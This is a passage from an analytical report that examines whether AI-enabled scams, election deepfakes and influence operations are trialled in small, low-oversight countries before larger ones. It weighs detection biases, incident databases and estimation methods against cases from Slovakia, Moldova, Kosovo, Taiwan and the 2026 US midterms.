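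The same reasoning applies to misuse. A criminal who spends a month building a voice-cloning scam can try it on far more people in English than in Estonian. The tools may also reach large languages first. Daepp and colleagues found in 2024 that AI was still less capable in many of India's smaller languages, though it helped small teams expand into new regions. A fraudster can't develop a new tactic in a language that the available models handle badly, even if few people are watching.

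Cambridge Analytica's history fits this pattern at least as well as it fits Wylie's account, since the company adapted military methods and university research and then sold its services in many countries. The two predictions differ on the order in which a tactic appears in different places, which an investigator could check. If English versions of scams regularly appear months before the Latvian ones, even after allowing for slower detection in Latvian, scammers are not developing them in Latvia.

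## First use and first detection

Slower detection is hard to correct for because hardly anyone records when a tactic is first used. The first detection may come days later in a closely watched setting but years later in a low-oversight one, and an unnoticed campaign has no detection date.

These gaps make the proving-ground claim hard to refute or support. Its defenders can say that any missing case went undetected, but they can't cite undetected cases as evidence.

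### How detection can reverse the order

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a scam running in Latvia has a 5% chance of detection each month and the same scam in Germany has a 50% chance. A gang starts in Latvia and adds Germany six months later. The chance that nobody in Latvia notices during those six months is

0.95⁶ ≈ 0.74

From then on, people in either country can notice first. In any given month, the chance that only Germany reports the scam is 0.5 × 0.95 = 0.475. The chance that only Latvia does is 0.05 × 0.5 = 0.025, and the chance that both do is also 0.025. If neither does, the same odds apply the next month. Germany therefore comes first in this later stage with a probability of 0.475 / 0.525, or about 0.90, and the chance that it comes first overall is

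0.74 × 0.90 ≈ 0.67

So in two thirds of these histories, anyone who sorted the reports by date would wrongly conclude that the scam started in Germany rather than Latvia. The gang would have to spend at least 13 months in Latvia before moving to make it more likely than not that the first report came from there.

The same monthly chances give different results if the scam starts elsewhere.

| What really happened | Latvia reports first | Both in the same month | Germany reports first |
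|---|---|---|---|
| The scam starts in Latvia and reaches Germany six months later | 30% | 3.5% | 66.5% |
| The scam starts in both countries at once | 5% | 5% | 90% |
| The scam starts in Germany and reaches Latvia six months later | under 0.1% | under 0.1% | over 99.8% |

The first report is most likely to come from Germany whether the scam started in Germany, in Latvia or in both at once, so a first report from Germany is weak evidence of where it began. Such a report is only 1.5 times as likely if the scam started in Germany as if it started in Latvia. A first report from Latvia is much stronger evidence. It is about six times as likely if the scam started in Latvia as if it started in both countries at once, and about 400 times as likely as if it started in Germany.

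In the example, the scam runs until somebody notices it. Many campaigns end sooner, particularly those tied to an election. With the same monthly chances, a three-month campaign has a 14% chance of ever being noticed in Latvia and an 88% chance in Germany.

A lack of misuse reports in a small language is ambiguous for another reason. Schroeder and colleagues describe a "double asymmetry" in African languages with little training data: the shortage holds back both attackers who rely on AI models to write for them and the automated tools that would catch them. The lack of reports could therefore mean that there is little misuse or that much of it goes unseen.

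### Biases that favour small places

Other biases work in the opposite direction. If 100 tactics each began in Latvia and Germany at the same moment, about five would be reported first in Latvia by luck. Someone who remembered those five and forgot the other 95 would have a convincing set of case studies. Stories such as "patient zero" and the "petri dish" make such selective memory more likely because they give people a pattern that a small case fits.

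Journalists also prefer what is new. The first deepfake of a candidate may make international news even if the election is tiny, while the fiftieth may get no coverage anywhere. *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media*, a working paper by the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, sorts media reports of AI incidents into 14 themes. Some themes took up a growing share of coverage, some came and went, and others declined. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), a paper on insurance for AI systems, notes that public interest in AI increases the number of reported incidents, but that individual incidents get less coverage as AI becomes routine. Its authors suspect that under-reporting is by far the larger effect.

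Fading press interest can also distort the apparent order of events. The press may report a small case in Latvia when a scam is new, then ignore a larger one in Germany because the scam is already familiar. News coverage is an unreliable guide to frequency even for plane crashes. Van der Meer and colleagues, cited in *The FlightFinder Occurrence Corpus* (2026), found that coverage per fatal accident rose between 1996 and 2017 while accidents became rarer.

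A list's start date can also put a small country at the top. *Spitting Images*, the German Marshall Fund's tracker of deepfakes in elections, begins on 1 September 2023, about a month before a Slovak parliamentary election in which fake audio of a party leader attracted wide attention. Slovakia is an early entry partly because the Fund chose that start date.

AI companies choose which of their own cases to publish and have reason to pick the most notable ones. Their ban totals are also hard to compare, because a company that spends more on detection will ban more accounts, as *Underwriting the Agent Economy* points out.

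### How a case gets into a database

Most public evidence about AI misuse comes from databases of news reports. Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026), in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, describe six filters that a case must pass to enter one. The harm must be detectable, and somebody must recognise that AI was involved. Somebody must make a record that survives, and the record must reach a person who reports it. The report must then reach the database, and the case must fit the database's definitions.

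The chances of passing each filter multiply, so a moderate disadvantage at each one becomes a large disadvantage overall. If a case in English has an 80% chance of passing each filter, it has a 26% chance of passing all six. A case in Latvian with a 50% chance at each filter has a 1.6% chance of passing all six. If both kinds of case were equally common, the database would record about 17 English cases for every Latvian one.

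According to Mengesha and colleagues, the cases most likely to be reported are dramatic and novel, clearly involve AI, and have outspoken English-speaking victims. They warn that case counts don't separate how often people report harm, how widely they use AI, and how often that use causes harm. Deliberate misuse is especially hard to count because attackers don't disclose it and failed attacks go unreported. When the researchers tried their method on deepfake scams and cyberattacks, they could not classify the trend in either.

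One suggestion is to compare the same source at two dates, since a steady bias cancels out. The comparison could show whether AI fraud is growing in Latvia, but not whether it reached Latvia before Germany, because the biases in the two countries differ.

Laws that require companies to report incidents could reduce the dependence on news. As of May 2026, only the European Union, California and New York had such laws for AI, with New York's taking effect in 2027, and none required the reports to be made public. Aviation has had international rules on accident investigation for much longer, yet *The FlightFinder Occurrence Corpus* cites a finding that only 57% of 269 commercial accidents between 2018 and 2023 had a published final report.

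### The AI Incident Database and the OECD monitor

The AI Incident Database relies on public submissions, which editors group into incidents. Atherton and McGregor (2026) acknowledge in *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* that the database probably over-represents wealthy countries, prominent companies, spectacular events and English-language reporting. They tell researchers not to treat a lack of records from a country as evidence that nothing happened there.

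Two of the guide's rules affect attempts to trace where a tactic began. First, editors enter the date of the event if they know it. Otherwise they use the date when harm first occurred, then the date of a legal filing or first report, and the publication date only as a last resort. A list sorted by date therefore mixes dates of use with dates of detection, which according to the guide can differ by months or years. Second, an incident must involve harm or a near miss. A trial post that fooled nobody would probably not qualify, so the database probably omits the small, failed experiments that would be the best evidence of testing.

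The OECD's AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor is larger and mostly automated. The OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* explains how it works:

1. A news service processes more than 150,000 articles a day and groups those about the same event.
2. Language models check about 1,000 AI-related events a day and keep those that describe an actual or potential harm. (The page gives the number kept as about 10 a day in one place and 30 in another.)
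3. Another model writes a summary and identifies the country from three articles by different outlets, chosen partly by each outlet's rank in its own country.
4. The system adds further articles for up to four days. It is likely to treat anything later as a separate event.

The OECD's monitor tracks incidents through news reports, which is a reasonable way to follow the news but a poor way to date the first use of a tactic. If a journalist discovers in June that a Maltese network was active in January, the monitor will pick up the story in June. The OECD also says the collection is probably only a subset of all incidents.

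*When AI Fails, What's Next?* (2026), a study of how organisations respond to AI failures, used 7,027 entries from the OECD monitor, 1,200 from the AI Incident Database and 1,478 from a similar collection, AIAAIC, all based on news reports. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026) used the same three collections to study harm to children and found that they relied mainly on English-language news, legal and regulatory reporting. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026), an analysis of 1,901 AI incidents, warns that such databases over-represent large, English-speaking companies and organisations.

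The best published figures on where recorded AI incidents occur concern Africa. *Strengthening AI Incident Monitoring and Reporting in Africa for Global AI Safety* (Iradukunda, 2026) reports that African countries, home to more than 1.5 billion people, accounted for an average of about 1.3% of incidents in the OECD monitor and 4.2% in the AI Incident Database between February 2020 and July 2026. The database's editors scan African news sites and fact-checkers, which may partly explain why its share is about three times as high. Iradukunda attributes the overall shortage to harms that never become public. Most of the recorded African incidents are deepfakes, scams and other harms involving information, perhaps because these are easier to discover than harms inside institutions.

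### Collections about elections

The Political Deepfakes Incidents Database has a narrower scope. Walker, Schiff and Schiff (2024) report in *Merging AI Incidents Research with Political Misinformation Research* that they began collecting in June 2023, though some entries date back to 2017. They started with well-known cases in English-language social media posts and popular news sites, then followed links to find others. They limited the first phase to the United States and left out audio-only recordings. Both limits would have excluded the Slovak audio, so someone looking for the earliest election deepfakes would get different answers from this database and *Spitting Images*.

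*Spitting Images* covers the whole world, but its criteria make it hard for small cases to qualify. A deepfake needs international news coverage or a fact-checker's analysis, and if only a small local outlet has reported it, the team looks for a second source. The team monitors news about national elections and adds a local election only if mainstream media cover the deepfake. It also excludes AI-written text, although a text campaign is cheap to test.

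The broadest election survey is *The Role of Generative AI Use in 2024 Elections Worldwide* (2025), by the International Panel on the Information Environment (IPIE), a scientific body based in Switzerland. It found 215 incidents across the 50 countries that held competitive national elections in 2024. Four fifths of the countries had at least one, so AI use in elections was clearly not confined to the places with the most reporters. The survey is limited evidence about testing, however. According to an IPIE press release (2025), it covered only national elections and relied on media reports. The ten countries with no incidents may have had no AI use or no one reporting it. The researchers could not identify the source of 46% of incidents, so nobody can check whether the actors behind those incidents later appeared elsewhere.

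Press attention to AI in elections is uneven. The German think tank DGAP searched for news articles on the subject before elections in several countries and found the most for the United States. The Global Investigative Journalism Network (GIJN) warned in 2024 that many newsrooms would concentrate on votes in the US, Britain and the EU. The news site Rest of World started a tracker that April to cover the countries those newsrooms might miss.

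Academic research has a similar slant. Schroeder and colleagues cite Grub and Humprecht's *Defining the Role(s) of AI in Disinformation Research* (2025), a review of 123 English-language studies, for the focus on US events it found. Authors in the Global North, who wrote 65 of the studies, and in the Global South, who wrote 58, shared this focus. Only three studies came from Africa and three from South America. English was the most common language of the data, with 58 studies, followed by Arabic with five. Forty studies examined Twitter (now X) and ten examined Facebook. Grub and Humprecht acknowledge that some of this slant comes from including only publications in English.

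### Better evidence

Some evidence depends much less on who reported a case first. For judging where a tactic began and whether the same people took it elsewhere, the main kinds rank roughly as follows, from strongest to weakest:

1. Internal records, such as leaked documents, chat logs and seized computers, can reveal dates, test results and intentions. They are rare, and sales material among them may exaggerate. An insider's memory, such as Wylie's account of Cambridge Analytica, covers the same ground but is less reliable.
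2. Code, servers or account networks that turn up in two countries can link the cases. Grub and Humprecht cite research by Santana and colleagues, who found that a network of automated accounts from Brazil's 2014 and 2018 elections reappeared in later campaigns around the world. This is good evidence that the accounts moved, but it is weaker evidence about who ran them, since operators can rent a network to clients who have never heard of one another.
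3. Dates of domain registration and account creation can push a case back to before anyone reported it. They need care, because an operator may leave a domain unused for a year or buy accounts that somebody else created long ago.
4. Overlap between independent lists of cases can show how much everybody missed. It does not show where any particular tactic began.
5. The order of published reports is the weakest evidence, for the reasons above.

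Useful traces of AI use sometimes survive by luck. An article on a Chinese content farm contained a stray line from an AI prompt asking for a rewrite of at most 500 words in Traditional Chinese for readers in Taiwan. Someone deleted the line within two minutes, but a team led by the political scientist Austin Wang found it in the post's editing history. Jao (2026) argues in *China's Disinformation Operations in Taiwan Are Changing with AI* that the line points to Taiwan specifically, not just to readers of Traditional Chinese in general. Investigators can rarely get such direct evidence of the intended audience from an article alone.

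### Estimating what everyone missed

Comparing two lists is a standard way to estimate the size of a hidden population. Biologists used it early on to count fish. They catch and mark some fish, return them to the water and later make a second catch. If a fifth of the second catch has marks, the first catch was probably about a fifth of all the fish. Binette and Steorts (2021), in *On the Reliability of Multiple Systems Estimation*, give the formula:

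N = n₁n₂ / m

Here N is the estimated total, n₁ and n₂ are the lengths of the two lists, and m is the number of cases on both.

Suppose that an AI company lists 40 influence operations and outside researchers list 30, with 6 on both lists. The company found 6 of the researchers' 30, which suggests that its coverage is 20%. Its 40 operations would then be a fifth of the total:

40 × 30 / 6 = 200

The researchers would have found 15% of the operations. The two lists together contain 64 different operations, so another 136 would be undiscovered. The estimated total is sensitive to small changes in the overlap. It would be 300 with 4 shared cases and 150 with 8.

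The British government used a more elaborate version to estimate how many potential victims of modern slavery there were in 2013. Police, local authorities, charities and others had together listed 2,744 people, and the estimate was 10,000 to 13,000. Binette and Steorts describe nearly two centuries of argument about such methods. The main difficulty is that nobody can tell from the listed cases how likely the missing ones were to escape notice.

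*Doubly Robust Machine Learning for Population Size Estimation with Missing Covariates* (2026), a paper on deaths in Gaza, sets out four assumptions behind the two-list formula. The population must stay the same while the lists are compiled, every case must have the same chance of appearing on a given list, the lists must be independent, and cases must be matched correctly across lists. Influence operations can violate all four because they start and stop, some are much easier to find than others, investigators exchange information, and two teams may give the same operation different names.

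Shared tips make coverage look higher than it is. Suppose the company in the example tells the researchers about nine operations they had missed. The researchers now list 39, and 15 are on both lists. The formula gives 40 × 39 / 15 = 104 operations, about half the true number, and the company's apparent coverage rises from 20% to 38% although it has detected nothing new. Coverage looks too low if the researchers instead avoid cases the company has already published. With an overlap of 2, the estimate would be 40 × 30 / 2 = 600.

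The public collections are not independent either. The German Marshall Fund takes some of its cases from the AI Incident Database, and both that database and the OECD monitor draw on the news. A widely reported deepfake will probably appear in all three, so an estimate of missing cases based on their overlap would be too low.

Unequal chances of detection cause a similar error, even if investigators never speak to one another. Suppose that 50 of the 200 operations are in English and 150 are in small languages. The company finds 30 of the English ones and 10 of the others, while the researchers find 25 and 5. About 15 operations will be on both lists, nearly all of them in English. The formula then gives a total of 80 operations and company coverage of 50%, when the true coverage is 20% overall and about 7% in small languages.

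A partial remedy is to do the calculation separately for each group of languages. This gives the right answer for English, 30 × 25 / 15 = 50. For the small languages, the expected overlap is a third of one operation, so the two lists will usually have no case in common, and the formula then can't give an estimate.

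## AI in local and small-country elections

Election deepfakes are easier to date than most AI misuse, because a fake has to come out before a fixed polling day and its target has good reason to denounce it. They are therefore a fair test of the premise about timing, which five well-known cases seem to support.

| Election | Polling day | When the fake circulated | Who made it | When the public learned of it |
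|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delhi, regional | 8 February 2020 | 7 February | A party and a communications firm | 18 February |
| South Korea, local | 1 June 2022 | May | Unclear | During the campaign |
| Chicago, mayoral (first round) | 28 February 2023 | The last days before the vote | Unknown | Before the vote |
| Slovakia, parliamentary | 30 September 2023 | 28 September | Unknown | Before the vote |
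| New Hampshire, presidential primary | 23 January 2024 | 21 January | A political consultant | 22 January |

The gaps between first use and first detection in these elections were too short to have changed the order of the cases. The longest was eleven days, in Delhi. But the order supports the proving-ground claim only if someone reused a method from one of these elections in a later, larger one.

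### Who was behind the five fakes

The BJP, which governed India but not the Delhi capital region, filmed its Delhi leader, Manoj Tiwari, speaking Hindi. To make him appear to address voters in their own language, a communications firm then altered his lip movements to fit new soundtracks in English and in Haryanvi, which is spoken in a neighbouring state. Party workers spread the videos through thousands of WhatsApp groups the day before the vote. No monitor caught them, and the story came out because people involved in the project described it to a journalist at Vice.

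For the 2024 general election, the BJP used AI to translate Prime Minister Narendra Modi's speeches into several regional languages. This is the only one of the five cases in which the same actor later used a related method in a much larger election. But there is no evidence that the party learned anything from Delhi, and by 2024 the tools had improved so much that any party could have had the idea without trying it in a smaller election first. The Delhi videos fit the home-market explanation better than the proving-ground one.

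In South Korea, an AI likeness of Yoon Suk-yeol appeared in the country's most closely watched election before one appeared in a small local race. Yoon's campaign for the March 2022 presidential election openly used an avatar called "AI Yoon". In May, after he had taken office, a video circulated in which a synthetic Yoon endorsed his party's candidate for head of Namhae, a rural county. The opposition objected because a sitting president has to stay neutral in elections. The video was meant to help the candidate, but it is less clear who made it.

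The Chicago fake was an audio clip in which the voice of Paul Vallas, a candidate for mayor, seemed to speak lightly of police killing civilians. A Twitter account posing as a local news outlet posted it, Vallas's campaign denounced it, and the account soon disappeared. Vallas still came first in that round, but lost the runoff in April. The clip's maker is unknown, so nobody can say what they did next. The obvious guess is a local opponent, which would make this another case of someone targeting an election in their own area.

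Steve Kramer, a consultant who had worked for one of Joe Biden's primary rivals, commissioned the New Hampshire robocall, in which a clone of Biden's voice told Democrats to save their votes for November. Voters complained, the state's attorney general announced an investigation the next day, and investigators traced the calls through the phone companies that carried them. Kramer said he had wanted to warn people about AI. The Federal Communications Commission fined him $6 million, but a jury acquitted him of the criminal charges in 2025. He too was working in his own country and profession, and the publicity left him little chance of quietly repeating the tactic in a bigger race.

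### The election calendar

Small elections would probably have come first in the table even if nobody had preferred them as targets, because there are far more of them. Analysts later linked the fake Biden call to software from ElevenLabs, which opened its voice-cloning service to the public in January 2023. Chicago voted the next month, but the first contests of the next US presidential race were still a year away. The fake Biden call came within a week of the first of these, the Iowa caucuses, so anyone who wanted to disrupt a presidential vote with the new tool could hardly have started sooner.

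The order also depends on which cases go into the table. In April 2023, the Republican National Committee released an attack ad made of AI images within hours of Biden announcing that he would run again. In August 2023, a fabricated recording of Ko Wen-je, a candidate for president of Taiwan, was circulating, according to *Taiwan's Election Needs a Deepfake Law That Works* (Lin, 2026). Both cases involved heavily scrutinized presidential races and came before the Slovak clip, so including them makes the progression from small to large much less clear.

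A sounder test would compare rates, such as the number of fakes per hundred contested races, in local and national elections. The IPIE's survey of 2024 elections covers only the national side. Audio and video are also the easiest fakes to notice. Text operations, such as the automated account networks in Ghana and Rwanda or those that Anthropic found in Malaysia, Bangladesh and Kenya, have no single victim who can come forward and say the content is fake.

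### The Slovak clip

Slovakia's fake is the most famous of the five. In it, Michal Šimečka, who led the pro-European opposition, seemed to discuss electoral fraud with a prominent journalist. Both quickly denied it. But the clip came out during the pre-election "silence period", when Slovak law bars the media from discussing the campaign, and it went viral. Šimečka then lost to Robert Fico, who had promised to end military aid to Ukraine. Commentators wondered if this was the first election that deepfakes had swung.

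De Nadal and Jančárik (2024), in *Beyond the deepfake hype*, find that idea reductive. Much of the speculation started from exit polls that had put Šimečka ahead, but De Nadal and Jančárik point out that many of Fico's supporters distrust pollsters and refuse to answer them, so the polls probably understated his vote. The gap between the exit polls and the result also can't measure persuasion that happened two days earlier, because people answer exit polls after they have voted, and any votes the clip had changed would already be in the polls.

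Other factors also favored Fico. Websites and social media accounts had pushed pro-Kremlin stories in Slovakia since at least 2010. Before the election, only 18% of Slovaks trusted their government, and more than half believed false stories about election manipulation. Almost four in five saw Russia as a traditional Slavic brother. With public opinion like this, Fico could win without a deepfake, but the public was also unusually ready to believe a recording about rigged votes.

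De Nadal and Jančárik don't conclude that the clip was harmless. It seems to have spread widely on pro-Fico Telegram channels, where outsiders have trouble measuring reach, and prominent politicians shared it. That would put it in Category 5 of the Breakout Scale. But evidence is missing on how many people heard the clip before voting, and how many of them then switched sides or stayed at home. Without those numbers, there is no basis for claiming either that it decided the election or that it changed no votes.

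The Slovak case is equally weak evidence of a rehearsal for larger elections. If the maker was Slovak, they were targeting their own country's election. If the maker worked for Russia, the chance of a Slovak government that would stop arming Ukraine was reason enough to interfere, and the silence period made the country easier to target for those two days. Last-minute fake audio appeared in larger elections afterwards, but it had also appeared in Chicago seven months before the Slovak case, and nobody has linked the clips.

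### Moldova and Kosovo

There is much better evidence of who was responsible in Moldova's parliamentary election of September 2025. Reset Tech, a non-profit that monitors online threats to democracy, investigated Restmedia, an English-language site that mimicked investigative journalism with material made entirely by AI tools. About a quarter of the material was about Moldova. AP's *Moldova's election faces AI-driven disinformation from Russia* reports that the site tried to mask its infrastructure, but its IP addresses and metadata led back to Russia. Restmedia also paid "engagement farms" in Africa to spread its stories through verified accounts on X.

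Expert Forum, a Romanian think tank, tracked 100 fake TikTok accounts with 13.9 million views in a month, and the Moldovan group Promo-Lex found another 500 with 1.3 million views in three days. Google said it had closed more than 1,000 YouTube channels since June 2024 for coordinated operations aimed at Moldova. The director of Reset Tech told AP that the operation was very large but not sophisticated, and asked why big companies couldn't find what a couple of his researchers had found.

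Reset Tech linked the network to Storm-1516, a Russian operation that had already used fakes to target the 2024 US presidential election, so its operators didn't need Moldova as a testing site for the basics. They may well have tried out new details there, such as hiring the engagement farms, but Russia had an obvious reason to care about the result, which would decide whether Moldova stayed on course for the European Union. Moldova was also no longer a low-oversight setting, since several research groups, the police and at least one large platform were already investigating before polling day.

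Kosovo had less protection. It held parliamentary elections in February and December 2025 and local ones in October. Prishtina Insight's *Disinformation and AI-Generated Videos Surged During Kosovo's Early Elections* reports that during the December campaign, fact-checkers at Krypometër found 55 false items, 47 of them about the election, and about 80 more on TikTok, 61 of them about the election. Most of the examples are old-fashioned: invented quotations and polls without a method or an author. The AI fakes included videos made to look like live broadcasts from Pristina airport, with the logos of local television stations, in which supposed emigrants endorsed or attacked the main parties.

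Whoever made those videos knew that Kosovars abroad fly home around the end of the year and that their votes matter. This suggests, but does not prove, that the videos were made locally. Foreign efforts took a different form. A local democracy group described sponsored articles from Russian and Serbian outlets attacking Serb opposition candidates, and other researchers found stories about a possible war with Serbia. The media regulator struggled to enforce its rules. If the soft-target explanation were right, Kosovo should have attracted outsiders with AI tools and no stake there, but nothing in Prishtina Insight's account points to any.

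### Why foreign and domestic actors choose different races

In France's municipal elections of March 2026, an operation linked to Russia targeted a candidate for mayor of Paris, and Storm-1516 was again the suspected network. But local races in general were less exposed to foreign interference than national ones. A foreign government has little to gain from influencing the mayor of a small French town, who has no say over sanctions or weapons.

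Suppose a campaign of fakes costs 10 and raises the chance of the desired result by two percentage points. If a friendly national government is worth 2,000 to a foreign state, the campaign's expected return is 40, so it is worth running. If a friendly mayor is worth 20 to the same state, the expected return is 0.4, far less than the cost. But a property developer who needs a building permit may value that mayor at 1,000, which makes the expected return 20, twice the cost.

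AI changes this by lowering the cost. If the campaign costs 0.3 instead of 10, even the foreign state makes a small net gain in the small town. Much of the old cost came from gathering local knowledge, such as who the candidates are, what they have promised and which chat groups people read. A model can collect a good part of that within minutes. Foreign states may therefore put more effort into local races, though the developer's profit also grows.

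Evidence from European national elections also suggests that the scale of foreign operations should not be overstated. Democracy Reporting International's *Access or Exit Democracy?* (2025), a review of two years of monitoring in the EU, judges coordinated manipulation to be a persistent threat but limited in numbers. In five elections, it found 735 TikTok accounts that impersonated parties or candidates. TikTok removed 78.9% of them after receiving the reports. It adds that domestic manipulation and foreign interference increasingly overlap, which makes it harder to tell who is behind either.

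### Taiwan, 28 November 2026

Foreign states usually ignore local races, with the major exception of Taiwan's elections for mayors and county chiefs. These elections measure support for the ruling Democratic Progressive Party (DPP), which Beijing regards as separatist, ahead of a presidential election in early 2028. Taiwan's National Security Bureau counted more than 2.5 million pieces of false or disputed information from China in the first nine months of 2026, up about 48% from 1.69 million a year earlier (Lee, 2026, *Taiwan security agency flags rise in Chinese disinformation ahead of local elections*). China has denied interfering in Taiwanese elections.

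The count of 2.5 million items doesn't separate AI content from the rest. China still does some of its work in Taiwan by hand. A network that Meta removed earlier in 2026 used Taiwanese internet addresses and about $15,000 of advertising, and it seems to have relied on manual coordination, according to Jao. But the bureau said China now uses AI to gather information on candidates' policies and polls, the kind of local knowledge that used to make small races expensive to target.

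The most detailed research on AI came from Vanderbilt University and Doublethink Lab, a Taiwanese non-profit. Barnes (2026), in *Personas falsas impulsionadas por IA estão em ação nas eleições de Taiwan*, a New York Times story reprinted in Brazil, describes fake accounts that began with posts of food, animals, celebrities and suggestive pictures. The researchers used a tool that compares word choice and tone to distinguish people from automated accounts. In October and November it detected old-style fake accounts, AI-driven ones, and hybrids that the researchers call "cyberborgs", in which a human operator posts alongside AI images. Some accounts had spent months posting provocative pictures on Instagram before they turned to politics on Threads, Meta's text-based platform. Webindia123's *US report flags China's use of AI personas in Taiwan's local elections* (2026) adds that the researchers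 found no evidence of personalised messages aimed at people with particular views, which they had expected because a Chinese company called GoLaxy had explored them.

In a separate investigation, BBC Verify and the Taiwanese outlet The Reporter found more than 500 fake videos, according to *九合一選舉倒數！BBC、《報導者》揭中國利用AI深偽技術介選台灣* (洪, 2026). Most carried the watermark "noxparable" or came from accounts of that name. Together, the videos had drawn tens of millions of views since May 2025, over half of them in the four months before the vote. The most widely shared one put the face of Puma Shen, the DPP's candidate for mayor of Taipei, on a man taking drugs. The evidence for a Chinese origin is circumstantial but fairly good: posting during office hours, simplified characters that people in Taiwan don't use, and links from some accounts to a Chinese company that Taiwan had already accused of such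 work.

Taiwan's government reported nearly 2,700 Threads accounts to Meta, almost all less than four months old, and said separately that some 260 accounts had spread over 2,150 AI videos. AsiaOne's *Taiwan tells Meta thousands of China-linked accounts seek to influence elections* (2026) reports that Meta removed the 2,700 accounts but described them as low-quality fakes, most without followers, none of which had posted about the election. Both sides could be right. An influence account caught while still posting unrelated material, such as horoscopes, would fit Meta's description, but so would ordinary spam. After the vote, Doublethink Lab reported on a more successful group of suspected China-linked accounts, and posts from 100 of them had drawn over 25 million views, according to CNA's *Suspected China-linked Threads accounts targeted Taiwan polls with thousands of posts* (2026).

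None of the four explanations fits Taiwan well. China targets Taiwan for its own sake, but Taiwan is not a soft target, because security services, prosecutors, foreign journalists and specialised researchers are all watching. 2026 was not a first trial either. The political scientist Austin Wang told Chew (2026, *Tackling doubt and distrust*) that he had also seen Chinese content farms change their subject and tone just before the 2022 elections and the 2024 presidential election. The slow-growing AI personas might still be practice for 2028. Investigators will be able to check by comparing whatever appears then with the watermark, company name and lists of accounts they already have.

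Taiwanese people made or spread many fakes themselves. By 16 November the police had handled 251 cases of election disinformation, and 145 of these, involving 193 Taiwanese suspects, had gone to the judicial authorities. Chew also reports the police finding that a high proportion of false posts on other subjects came from overseas addresses. These findings would fit a division of labour in which locals attack candidates and foreigners attack trust in the state. They would also fit the limits of police reach, since Taiwan's police can question suspects in Taiwan but not in mainland China. A senior officer admitted that suspects hide their origin with VPNs.

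### A deepfake law that nobody used

Since 2023, candidates in Taiwan, including local ones, have been able to ask the police for a forensic examination of suspected deepfakes of themselves. If the police confirm the fake, the candidate can demand that platforms remove it, and a platform that takes longer than two days risks a fine. But the Central Election Commission had received no requests by May 2026, and press coverage in late September confirmed that the number was still zero, Lin writes.

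Lin blames the law's design for the lack of requests, which can't be due to a shortage of deepfakes. The law protects only candidates and the parties to a recall vote, and only once the official election notice is issued, usually 40 to 120 days before the vote. The Ko Wen-je recording came out too early to qualify. The police must also certify that the material is false, which they couldn't do in 2023 for a video that supposedly showed a vice premier entering a hotel room with a woman.

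Only the national Criminal Investigation Bureau has the forensic software, but a candidate for a county council would go to the nearest police station. Hsu Hsin-ying, a legislator, warned that cases would back up in the final week if a hundred arrived in a day, according to 廖 (2026), in *揭深偽鑑識「中央有技術、地方沒招數」漏洞 徐欣瑩質疑：影響年底選舉恐動搖民主*. Hsu was an opposition candidate for county chief, but the backlog she described would affect every party.

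Prosecutors were busier. In June, the Taipei office set up a national centre for major deepfake cases and assigned three prosecutors to it (三立新聞網, *北檢成立「全國重大深度偽造假訊息處理中心」 為年底選戰做好準備*, 2026). In Yunlin, a rural county, prosecutors opened a case over a video, spread through local chat groups, that invented affairs between a candidate and several female politicians (三立新聞網, *AI深偽造假「劉建國情史」網路瘋傳！雲檢要查了*, 2026). Taoyuan prosecutors took only 20 days to charge a man who had shared fake audio of Shen without checking it, and they asked for a year in prison (三立新聞網, *快訊／深偽沈伯洋音頻！桃園男「沒查證就轉發」桃檢火速起訴求刑1年*, 2026). These elections did have oversight, but little of it came from the law written for that purpose. The Taoyuan man had also only shared the recording, and finding its maker is harder.

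### Signed fakes in the US midterms

In the United States, the AI fakes that attracted the most money in 2026 ran openly as political advertisements. *The AI attack-ad nightmare is coming true* (Solender, 2026) reports that the Wesleyan Media Project, which tracks political advertising, identified 220 AI-generated advertisements through 11 October. They had $137 million behind them, mostly from Republicans, or over $600,000 per advertisement. The project's figure for the whole 2024 election cycle was $50,000, according to *How AI muddies the waters ahead of U.S. midterm elections?* (2026), an article by Xinhua, China's state news agency. Better detection may explain some of the increase, but with the total more than 2,700 times higher, much of the growth could be real.

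These advertisements ran in some of the most closely watched races in the country. In the Texas Senate race, Republican Ken Paxton's campaign showed his opponent, James Talarico, defacing a Bible with crayon. A Republican candidate for governor of Pennsylvania used an artificial Josh Shapiro talking about taxes, abortion and data centres. In Georgia, a group allied with Senate Republicans ran deepfakes of Senator Jon Ossoff having beauty treatments. They didn't mention AI, and Georgia law didn't require them to. A Michigan advertisement showed an invented scene of a candidate laughing over a "Death to America" card, but included a written and spoken disclosure.

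Oversight was low even though people noticed almost all of these deepfakes, and almost nothing was done in response. Four states prohibit some uses of deepfakes in political advertisements and 27 more require disclosure, but no federal law specifically addresses them. California tried to go further, but Lin recounts that a federal judge struck down one of its laws on free-speech grounds and another because federal law shields platforms from liability for what users post. A campaign that can air a deepfake under its own name, and keep it on air, has no reason to test one in a small town first.

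Germany had a milder case in its most important election, the 2025 federal election. Democracy Reporting International found that about 7% of the Facebook and Instagram posts from the far-right party AfD's own accounts contained AI-generated content.

Spending figures overrepresent expensive races, and the Wesleyan project called its own count "almost certainly" too low. A school board candidate who makes a deepfake on a phone and posts it in a neighbourhood group adds nothing to the $137 million. But such candidates had an autumn of Senate advertisements to copy, much as somebody in Namhae had the president's avatar. The mayoral and council races of 2027 will be the first good chance to see how many candidates copy them.

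## Influence networks that move from country to country

Most election fakes are single clips by unknown makers, so nobody can trace the makers to a second country. Lasting networks are easier to trace because their operators keep accounts and websites running for months or years and leave evidence such as a server address or a stray AI prompt. If people who misuse AI carry lessons from small countries to large ones, at least some of these operators should have done so.

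### What counts as transfer

A tactic has transferred when the same operator, code, prompts or infrastructure appears in a second country in a changed form. The operator or material must be the same because unrelated operators can have the same idea or buy the same software. The form must change because a network can add a country without learning anything. To support the proving-ground claim, the first country must also have less oversight than the second.

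Evidence rarely shows that a network moved from one country to another. While investigating a Chinese operation about American technology and tariffs, OpenAI noticed an X account that had posted a ChatGPT-made cartoon of President Trump. The account had also posted images of the Philippine president, Ferdinand Marcos Jr., that accounts from an earlier Chinese operation had already shared. This sequence would fit a network that moved from the Philippines to the United States, but anyone can copy a picture, and OpenAI called the overlap insufficient to establish a connection.

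### Synthetic news presenters

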